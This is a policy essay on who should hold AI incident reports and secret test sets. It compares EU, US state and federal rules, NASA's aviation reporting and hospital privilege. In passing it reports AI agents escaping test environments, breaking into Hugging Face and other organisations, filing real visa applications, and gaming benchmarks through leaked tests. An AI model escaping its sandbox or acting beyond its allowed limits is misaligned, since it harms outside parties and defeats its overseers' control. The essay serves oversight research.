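An incident report under the EU code contains more than its American counterparts. California and New York ask for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers report the chain of events, the harm, their response and, later, an analysis of the root cause. They update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then file a final version within 60 days. They also include any patterns from their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The AI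 Office can therefore learn about near misses from these reports, but only after a serious incident.

The same laws give agencies a limited supply of evaluation results. Large developers in California must send the emergency office summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. New York's law has a similar rule. Developers who follow the EU code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and give them to the AI Office if it asks. These records do not amount to pooled results, because each developer chooses which tests it reports on. The reporting rules also don't give agencies custody of held-out test sets.

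Article 78 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act, especially to protect trade secrets and source code. The Act also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the article for favouring companies, because regulators may disclose only what is "strictly necessary", which the Act does not define, and a company can often obstruct access just by asserting that something is confidential. This criticism was a prediction about how the rule would work, since it predates the AI Office's enforcement powers over AI models, which began in August 2026. A strict confidentiality rule would also make developers more willing to deposit logs, though it would frustrate researchers.

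### Reporting the Hugging Face breach

The first large test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is plausible under the wording of SB 53, because nobody was killed or injured and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The deception clause concerns a model deceiving its own developer, which is different from breaking into another company's computers, and officials would also have needed evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

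Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. New York's shorter deadline won't change this, because the definition is the same. Fischer and Presta describe the definition in Illinois's new law as essentially the same.

OpenAI notified the EU of the breach, but it is unclear whether it had to. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's list of harms covers this breach. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail. A developer could therefore argue that a breach counts only if it also caused one of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious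 incidents, but they aren't binding.

This uncertainty has already affected another case. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that, in the Hugging Face case, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, but that seems premature. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission was still assessing the replies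 in early December, and formal probes could open that month.

The follow-up questions show the advantage of an agency with legal powers, since an industry exchange could have asked them but not required answers. Those powers might also make a developer hesitate to volunteer information. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach and now faces a possible fine from the same institution.

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Lower thresholds would have caught more of the summer's failures, but they could overwhelm a small office with cases like the tens of thousands under investigation in September. An agency could ask for counts and patterns of minor near misses and require full reports only for the worst cases.

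A named recipient helps even without any threshold. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox.

### The American and British institutes

CAISI (part of NIST) and AISI get their information through voluntary agreements. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) lists CAISI's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The earliest, from 2024, gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI focuses on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. Most of the data it holds are records of its own tests, which it doesn't have to publish.

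AISI is part of a British ministry and has unusually deep access to models. Developers let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure what a model can do, not just what the public version will do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one exercise that produced 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. The institute keeps the full logs from such runs, shares findings with the developers and publishes selected results.

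But neither institute is fully a custodian yet. Neither has regular depositors or a published rule for how university researchers can apply for the logs. Each institute decides on access case by case, within terms that developers have accepted. If a developer ended its agreement, the institute would keep its old records but could no longer test that company's unreleased models. Nothing in Hatheway's account of CAISI suggests that it could compel the company to return.

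### The White House process

In October 2026 the American federal government began to build a channel for incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how this followed Anthropic's own report to the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form but had found the real form online. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process.

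The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those caused mainly by an attacker's hidden instructions. A control near miss is an event that wasn't a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can report both to the three agencies, which also ask them to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause.

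The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach appear to fit this broad definition, but reporting under it is voluntary. Neither seems to meet California's narrower definition, under which reporting is compulsory. The task force's "must" changes little, because Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

Who receives the data also matters. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub for AI incidents at NIST, which sets standards but doesn't enforce rules, and compared it to NASA's role in aviation. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff, and those who let others see a redacted version of their report would get fuller access to the collection, much like the contributors-only pool discussed earlier. But staff could also share incidents with the Department of Justice and the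 Federal Trade Commission, with unspecified steps to limit retribution, and a developer's lawyer would probably see that as a reason not to file.

The October arrangement is further from the aviation model. NIST is only one of the three agencies that receive voluntary reports, and an official in the defence department is designing the wider process. That department is a large customer for AI, and in 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The NSA's position is more awkward because it protects American networks but also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign ones. A report that reveals a new way into a computer system could be useful to it for as long as the flaw stays secret. There is no evidence that it has used AI incident reports in this way, but a developer or a foreign customer could reasonably ask what rule would prevent it.

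### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD is less tied to national interests than a single country's agency because it answers to many governments, and it can't fine anyone. But its incident monitor, like the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Croxton and colleagues also complained in 2024 that the monitor lacked a proper way of classifying incidents and depended on the OECD's continued support to survive.

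The OECD may have more influence through its definitions than through its data. In draft guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) said it would align with the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. If national agencies described incidents in the same terms, they could compare anonymised summaries without exchanging confidential files.

Treaties and national laws also generally protect an international organisation's archives from searches and court orders, so a plaintiff would find it harder to obtain a developer's confidential report from one than from an ordinary company. A court could still order the developer to produce its own copy. The OECD would need its members' agreement to act as custodian, and China, which has several leading developers, isn't a member.

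### How neutral are agencies?

People who favour a public custodian often call it neutral because government officials usually gain nothing personally from a developer's success or failure. But the government that employs them may have a strong interest in the outcome. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation in which models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented it as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well have been right, but a Chinese developer would still be unwise to deposit its near-miss reports with CAISI, and a reader in another country would want to see the logs before relying on the comparison.

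Political control of agencies in the United States may also be tightening. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court rulings will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Slaughter* arose from the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member whom the law had protected from removal without cause. An agency whose leaders fear dismissal might withhold the failures of a company close to the White House while releasing those of its rivals.

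*Loper Bright* makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old statute to cover a new problem. That matters less for a custodian, which mostly has to follow rules on who may see its files. If Congress wrote those rules clearly, judges would apply them whatever a new administration preferred. The ruling could even protect depositors, because officials would find it harder to reinterpret a promise of confidentiality.

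*Slaughter* matters more for any new body meant to rely on secure tenure for its leaders. But NASA's administrator has never had that protection, and pilots have sent NASA confidential reports since 1976. Limits on what an agency may do with data seem to matter at least as much as its leaders' job security. Neither ruling affects state agencies directly, or the European and British bodies at all.

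The Federation's remedy is a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers, so that no developer could choose its own auditor. This would spread the work among several organisations, though whoever controlled the government could still pressure the clearinghouse.

States have begun to designate independent verification organisations, which are private bodies officially approved to check developers. This puts sensitive data in these organisations' files rather than the state's. Public-records laws generally don't cover a private organisation's files, but the exemptions that SB 53 and the RAISE Act give to reports held by the state don't cover them either. Protection then depends on the organisation's contracts and on any duty of confidentiality that the state attaches to the designation, and a court can still order the organisation to produce its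 files.

### Dependence on developers

Hatheway's criticism of CAISI is more about industry influence than political influence. The institute works through voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but denies that they are independent of industry. Because CAISI needs developers' permission for future tests, it has a reason to be tactful when it reports results.

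Supporters of voluntary access usually argue that an institute without legal powers has no other way to get access to models, and that voluntary access has let AISI run tests that few outsiders could. AISI has also published unflattering findings about companies whose cooperation it needs. These findings are good evidence that agreements don't silence an institute, but they can't show what it left out. A legal right of access would end the institute's dependence on companies' cooperation. The AI Office has such a right. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists access to models, and even their recall, among the Commission's powers from August 2026. However, the AI Office also enforces the rules, so developers have more reason to guard what they tell it. A legislature could instead give an institute the right to test models and leave penalties to another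 body.

AISI has also had to judge its own conduct. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, AI agents it was running took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering this, told those affected and published an account. It found no harm from the incident and acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour.

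The logs of that test therefore contain evidence about two developers' models and about the institute's mistakes. AISI has a stake in how people divide the blame, so it isn't neutral about these records, however honest its staff are. Its candour counts in its favour, as does its plan for an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. But AISI was still settling the scope of that review with METR when it published its account, and Hatheway notes that METR receives access and computing credits from developers. An agency that both tests models and stores other people's results would need a standing rule that gives an outside investigator the complete logs in such cases and gives the agency no say over what the investigator publishes, except for details that would help an attacker.

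## Confidential incident reports and legal protection for those who file them

A custodian of incident reports can offer the people who file them four protections. Confidentiality means the custodian knows who filed a report but won't tell outsiders. Anonymity means readers can't work out who filed it, and sometimes the custodian can't either. Privilege is a rule of evidence that prevents anyone from obtaining the report through a court or using it at a trial. Immunity from penalty stops a regulator from punishing the reporter for the incident, even if the regulator learns of it some other way.

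These protections guard against different people, so one can't replace another. In October 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, issued an order exempting safety information from public-records requests when industry groups share it with the agency. The exemption doesn't cover possible crimes, falsification or reckless conduct, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026). The order deals with disclosure, so it keeps reports from journalists but doesn't rule out fines or lawsuits. A developer with only this protection would still face a plaintiff with a court order, the threat McGregor thinks keeps companies silent.

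### One report's path through NASA

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and 92 people died. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only within the company. The FAA opened its own reporting programme the next spring. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the programme received no reports in six months, and that the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the distrust to an earlier study of near collisions, in which pilots believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted their data. NASA took over the programme in April 1976.

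Gabriel Accascina, who criticized the industry's SAFE proposal on CircleID, once filed a report with NASA after he flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a major airport in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out.

Under the current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot in his position has ten days to send NASA a written report, counted from the violation or from when he knew or should have known about it. The form includes an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA forwards it to the authorities, including the FAA, with the names attached.

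After a pilot files an incident report with NASA, an analyst may phone to ask for details, such as how two radio transmissions overlapped. The analysts are pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, combine reports of the same event into one record and destroy the original. After that, NASA can't name the pilot even if a court orders it to, which gives the pilot some of the protection of legal privilege even though no law grants it.

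NASA assigns every report to a broad category, but fewer than 20% enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. If a report reveals a hazard that other crews could encounter, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it, but it cannot order a repair. In 2023 one alert led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted X on pavement that pilots could mistake for a taxiway, and another led the FAA to correct a chart.

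The controller could presumably see Accascina's plane on radar, so the FAA might have opened a case even without Accascina's report. The FAA can't use the report against a pilot, but it can investigate from other evidence and record a violation. A pilot with the stamped strip then avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the first the FAA had found against the pilot in five years. A recorded violation therefore leaves the pilot without this protection for some time, even if it carries no penalty itself.

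Until 1979, the waiver protected everyone involved in a reported event, no matter who had filed the report. Eisenbraun recounts that Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, tried to abolish it. Bond complained that the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. Bond's critics replied that people would stop filing reports without the waiver. A congressman also found that about 28% of the blocked cases had been blocked because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. The two sides compromised on a waiver that protects only the person who files.

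This history is the closest we have to an experiment on immunity. An FAA scheme for reporting near collisions ran from 1968 to 1971, and most of the reports stopped after the FAA withdrew immunity, according to a lobbyist who was defending the NASA waiver. Reports to NASA's system kept increasing after its waiver narrowed, from over 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023. Reporters therefore seem to need some immunity, but it doesn't have to cover everyone involved.

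### What the numbers show

By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In 2022 NASA estimated that this and related systems cost $3.88 million a year for 100,000 reports, or about $39 each. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

The best evidence that the reports help comes from specific fixes. In the late 1970s, a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night reported that a controller had cleared him down to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. It was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. An effect on accidents overall is much harder to show, because after the TWA crash the FAA also required airliners to carry an alarm that warns crews of rising ground, and many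 other safety improvements followed. Opinions from the early years don't settle the matter either, because each side was defending its position on the waiver. Bond said the FAA's regional directors had learned nothing significant from the reports, while pilots' groups called them invaluable.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and the long rise before that partly reflects easier filing. People who want the waiver have an extra reason to report, so violations that somebody else witnessed are probably overrepresented. A custodian of AI reports would have the same problem, because a developer that filed forty near misses might be more careless than one that filed four, or just more honest.

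### Privilege for hospitals

American medicine protects incident reports through legal privilege instead of immunity. Under a 2005 federal law, a hospital can send its account of a medical error to a Patient Safety Organization, which analyses reports from many hospitals and advises them on how to prevent similar errors. Health insurers and the bodies that regulate or accredit hospitals can't run these organisations. The hospital's account and the organisation's analysis are privileged in almost all civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings. An injured patient can still sue and use their medical record to prove what happened, because the record isn't privileged under this law.

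Participation is voluntary. In 2019 the federal health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a Patient Safety Organization. Nearly all of these hospitals considered it valuable, and 80% said that its feedback had helped to prevent further harm, but they had all chosen to take part. The law also provided for a national network of databases, but the government published the first figures from it only in June 2019, partly because many hospitals recorded events in formats that didn't match the national one.

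Two other reviews by the inspector general are less encouraging and show no obvious fall in harm over a decade of privileged reporting. Doctors who examined patients' records judged that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital in October 2008 had suffered harm from their care, compared with 25% in October 2018. The reviews used somewhat different methods, and hospitals might have done worse without the law.

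Privilege has also proved less certain than hospitals hoped. In 2017 Florida's supreme court held that the federal law did not protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. The same problem could arise in AI if one law required developers to record near misses and another kept those records out of court, so legislators would have to say which law prevails.

| Protection | NASA's system | Patient Safety Organizations | California's AI law |
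|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes, except for accidents and crimes | Yes, with fines for unlawful disclosure | From public-records requests, but not from other state agencies |
| Anonymity | Yes, once NASA has removed identifying details | In the national data | In the yearly public summary |
| Privilege | None in the FAA's rules, but NASA soon has no names to give | Yes, with narrow exceptions | None |
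| Immunity from penalty | From fines and suspensions, on conditions | None | None |

### Removing names in a small industry

Anonymity works in aviation largely because the United States has more than 800,000 licensed pilots. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and people in the field know a lot about each of them.

Suppose five developers report to the same custodian, which publishes one near miss without naming the company or the model. The account mentions that an agent got out of its test environment while an outside evaluator was running the test, and that this happened two weeks before the model's release. If three of the five developers use outside evaluators for such tests, the mention of an evaluator leaves three candidates. If only one of those three released a model at the right time, the release date identifies it. Two details that narrowed the field of pilots by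 the same proportions would leave a very large crowd:

$$5 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1 \qquad\qquad 800{,}000 \times \tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 160{,}000$$

Rivals have a further advantage because they can rule themselves out. If one of the three developers that use outside evaluators reads the account, it has only two candidates left, even before considering the release date.

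A custodian could refuse to publish any detail that fits fewer than three developers, but with only five in the pool, this would remove most of what makes a report useful. Another developer can't check its own test environment for the same hole without knowing roughly where it was. The aviation groups faced a mild version of this choice in 1976, when they insisted that NASA delete airline names and aircraft models from its data. Pilots could still learn a lot from an account of a misheard instruction without knowing the airline, but AI developers may learn less from a report that doesn't identify the model.

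It would often be better for the custodian to publish the fix without describing the incident. It could advise every developer to block a particular kind of outgoing connection, much as NASA uses its alerts to ask an airport to repaint a sign, without identifying who had the problem. A well-informed rival might still guess. Developers therefore can't rely on anonymity as much as pilots do, and will have to depend more on privilege and immunity.

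### Reports that nobody can check

A pilot's incentive to report also depends on the probability $q$ that the regulator would find out without a report. If the fine is $F$, immunity is worth $qF$ to the pilot. In a hypothetical case where the fine is $1 million and radar catches nine violations in ten, immunity is worth $900,000. If only one in twenty is discovered, it is worth $50,000, which might not cover the legal fees for reviewing the report. Copying NASA's waiver might therefore achieve little for near misses inside a developer's own systems, because the developer would get immunity from a penalty it was unlikely to face.

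AI has partial substitutes for radar. Justin Philip Flores, the reader on CircleID who raised this problem, describes how a cloud firewall detected an escape by ROME, an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team took the escape for an ordinary security incident until they matched the firewall's timestamps with the training records, so only the developer could explain what the firewall had detected. The team then reported the escape as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and the media took months to notice.

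In its September 2026 policy brief, GovAI recommends more reliable attribution, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent responsible, and rules on what data developers must preserve. Attribution would raise $q$ by making it easier to trace a strange event on somebody's network to the company that caused it. Preserved logs would let an investigator check whether the company's report was candid. Neither measure helps much if an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems and nobody outside has reason to look.

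### The case for a safe harbour

Besides McGregor's point about lawsuits, supporters argue that the public loses little by protecting a report that would otherwise not exist. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay upfront and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The bond partly addresses the problem of low detection, since a developer that withheld reports could lose money, but somebody would still have to notice that reports were missing.

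Critics object that a safe harbour could excuse serious negligence. As Bond said in 1979, "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." The objection is stronger for AI developers than it was for pilots. A pilot is on board and so has a strong reason to avoid a crash, whereas a developer can save money on safeguards while other people suffer the consequences. A company can also file reports systematically to collect protection, as the airline with the blank forms apparently did. Injured passengers can still sue under NASA's waiver, but a broad liability shield for developers could leave victims without compensation.

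Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare nine American industries and find that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. They suggest building separate systems. For AI, a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious incidents, while a custodian without enforcement powers could receive confidential reports of near misses. This seems right, but it leaves open how far the protection for near-miss reports should go.

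Protecting only near misses removes part of the objection, because a near miss has no victim who would lose a claim. But the same fault can cause harm later. Suppose a developer reports in March that its agent almost leaked patients' files, does nothing about it, and in June the same fault leaks them. The March report would be the patients' best evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If the report is privileged, the safe harbour hides the negligence that critics are worried about. A legislature could make the protection lapse when a developer fails to fix the fault. GovAI already recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix failures and having someone check that they do.

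Another approach is to exclude intentional acts from protection, as NASA's system does. This works tolerably for pilots, since a pilot either meant to enter the airspace or didn't. In AI it would exclude very little. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a goal, but there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted them to. The exclusion would also have to cover recklessness, for example when managers let an agent keep its internet access after staff had warned that its safeguards were failing. But recklessness is a matter of degree, so a developer's lawyer couldn't be sure in advance which reports would qualify for protection, and would probably advise against reporting the worst incidents.

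A legislature could instead protect individual staff and leave the company liable. This is closest to the original, because NASA's waiver protects people rather than airlines. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, from flight attendants to technicians. However, an engineer at an AI developer has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so the law would have to forbid retaliation and override confidentiality agreements. If only three engineers had seen a near miss, their manager could probably guess who had reported it. The company might also tell its staff to write less down, because it would have no protection of its own.

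Independent investigation addresses negligence more directly, because investigators can read the logs instead of relying on the developer's account. GovAI would require it for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It points out that the investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. Independent investigation can be combined with some legal protection, as it is for American crashes. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on an accident in a suit for damages, but they can use much of the factual evidence its investigators gather. But investigations are expensive, so investigators could examine only a small fraction of near misses.

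A reasonable bargain would probably combine elements of each of these. The developer's own analysis of a near miss would be privileged but its logs would not, just as the privilege for a hospital's safety analysis doesn't cover medical records. Regulators would waive fines if the developer reported promptly, and the developer would lose both protections if it lied, acted recklessly or failed to fix the fault. Nobody has tried this for AI. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours before they are adopted generally, which makes sense because a privilege is hard to withdraw once companies have relied on it.

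### Reports from outsiders

Researchers and users who find flaws in other people's models mostly need protection from the developer, whose terms of service may forbid the testing that revealed the flaw. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that the researchers broke published testing rules. Unlike a safe harbour for developers, this promise doesn't require a new law or excuse harm to the public, so it is much easier to justify.

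The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would act as a custodian for outsiders' reports. A researcher would describe the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it occurs. The centre would alert the affected developers, companies that host models or build apps on them, and government agencies. It would set a period of secrecy for sensitive flaws, decide on requests to extend it, and publish the report afterwards. The centre's independence matters most when it decides on extensions, because a developer that funded it would have an obvious reason to ask for more time.

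No centre for confidential AI incident reports exists yet, but there are ways to report AI flaws and incidents. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them and found that only three let reporters stay anonymous. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same weakness.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form that turns one report into a file that several organisations' computers can read. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the reporter must fill in only six of up to 30 fields and then chooses who should receive the report.

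The reporting system that Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* doesn't store reports, so it isn't a custodian. This avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal, but it also means that nobody running the system looks for patterns or checks that a developer responded. When its release was announced in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

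MITRE runs a confidential reporting site that concentrates on attacks, and it holds the reports it receives. It removes identities before sharing incidents with a trusted group, and an organisation that submits an incident is considered for membership of that group. Its form is the longest in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, with 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, and requires reporters to identify themselves. MITRE therefore knows who the reporters are but keeps their identities confidential from other members. This lets its staff ask follow-up questions, but MITRE has no statutory privilege to protect the answers from a court.

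### Beyond the frontier developers

Reporting laws in the United States mostly cover the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model can't see what happens on other people's machines, so it has no incident to report. Matias and Zhang would base coverage on a system's autonomy, where people use it and what tools it controls, and would collect reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy it.

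Evidence from aviation supports collecting incident reports from several kinds of witness. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7% that someone else had also reported. Similarly, a hospital that uses an AI agent may know what harm the agent did, but only the developer can explain why.

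Wider coverage would also make anonymity more realistic. A near miss at one of several thousand hospitals is much harder to trace than one at a frontier developer, so a custodian could publish more detail about it. The custodian would need a way to handle the volume of reports, and NASA's practice of classifying every report but fully analysing only a minority is a sensible starting point. Frontier developers would remain easy to recognise however many other organisations joined, so their reports would still need the stronger legal protection.

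## Keeping test sets secret while letting them be used

A custodian can't keep a test set completely secret, because a model has to answer the questions to be scored. Evaluators usually test a leading model by sending their questions to the developer's servers, which gives the developer the test in readable form. An evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the model and run it privately, but the evaluator would then hold files that were very expensive to make and that a thief could misuse.

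Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define this double secrecy problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information that the owner needs from the evaluator, with $P_E$ and $R_E$ for the evaluator's side. The two have a mutual privacy problem if

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

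The evaluator and the developer each need something that the other wants to hide. For the evaluator, this can include the model's weights, its training data and a version without safeguards. The developer can run a model on questions without reading them, but it also wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and storing data securely. The easiest way to find out is to watch the evaluator work, which would reveal the questions. Bucknall and colleagues count such assurances as information. A custodian that both sides trusted could vouch for the evaluator without showing the developer any questions, so the developer would need less of what the evaluator wants to hide.

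Evaluators now mostly rely on promises to keep test sets secret. Some developers offer certain customers a service that keeps no record of their requests, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether evaluators get this service or could verify it. ARC Prize, which runs puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, responded to this problem by keeping two unpublished sets. It sends the "semi-private" set to commercial models, accepting some risk of a leak, and it withheld the fully private set even from OpenAI's o3. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) still reports a score on the semi-private set of the newer ARC-AGI-2. Evaluators can't easily insist on better terms, because they work under voluntary agreements that a developer can decline.

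### Private questions, public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a test's content private and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the rules for marking answers and adding up the marks. The design is what the test's makers want to measure and their evidence that the test measures it.

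One reason to keep test questions secret is that they can leak into a model's training data. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. That sample is very small, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Truong and colleagues add an argument from economics, that a developer who knows exactly what earns a good score can put all its effort there. In one economic model they cite, an employer tells a worker that one of two sets of weights will decide the bonus, but not which one, so the worker spreads effort across all the tasks. This result holds only under certain assumptions, such as that the worker dislikes risk. Truong and colleagues accept that openness can be better when working towards the test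 also produces real improvement.

They also argue for publishing the test's design, because a test presented as a measure of general intelligence might consist mostly of coding problems. Readers can't tell unless its makers explain what is in it and why.

Truong and colleagues compare five tests:

| Test | Kept private | Published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | The images | Procedures, error rates and named results | Limited detail about the tasks |
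| SAT, an American college entrance exam | Live questions | Specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Leaks between sittings |
| SEAL, run by the company Scale AI | Questions and pass thresholds | Broad categories and general method | Scale AI also sells training data |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | Nothing for long, but users keep writing new prompts | Logs, votes and the ranking formula | Developers can choose which version to show |
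| HELM, from Stanford | Almost nothing | Questions, outputs and scoring scripts | Developers can train on it |

The SAT is the most established example of a test with secret questions and a public design. Truong and colleagues think leaks matter less for the SAT because people have limited memories, whereas a company that runs a model receives every question word for word. They underrate organised cheating. In 2013 the College Board, which owns the SAT, cancelled a sitting across South Korea after questions leaked. The exam remains usable after such leaks because the College Board keeps writing new questions.

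Scale AI's SEAL is better at keeping questions secret than at earning trust. Scale AI excludes models that may have been exposed to the questions in an earlier test, but it also supplies developers with training data. If it writes both the training data and the tests, they may share patterns, and a client's model could do well without any leak. Scale AI therefore isn't neutral, and outsiders would struggle to spot such an advantage because they can't read the questions. Anyone can rerun HELM's tests and dispute a score, but a model might score highly because it has memorised the questions. Even HELM withholds some medical questions to protect patients.

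Truong and colleagues are less clear about the marking rule. They class it as private content and blame Chatbot Arena's public ranking formula for letting developers optimise for it. Yet they ask test makers to publish their scoring criteria. Bucknall and colleagues also see reasons to keep methods secret. They cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran their pollution controls properly only during the test. But a regulator has to know what a safety score means. A custodian could publish the standard (for example, what counts as dangerous help) with worked examples, and keep the program that applies it secret.

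### NIST's sequestered images

Since at least 2006, NIST has tested face recognition software on images that developers have never seen. It keeps both the images and the software secret by holding both itself. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a developer sends its software in encrypted and compiled form, which is hard to turn back into readable code. NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information, to use it only for the test and not to pass it to anyone else without permission.

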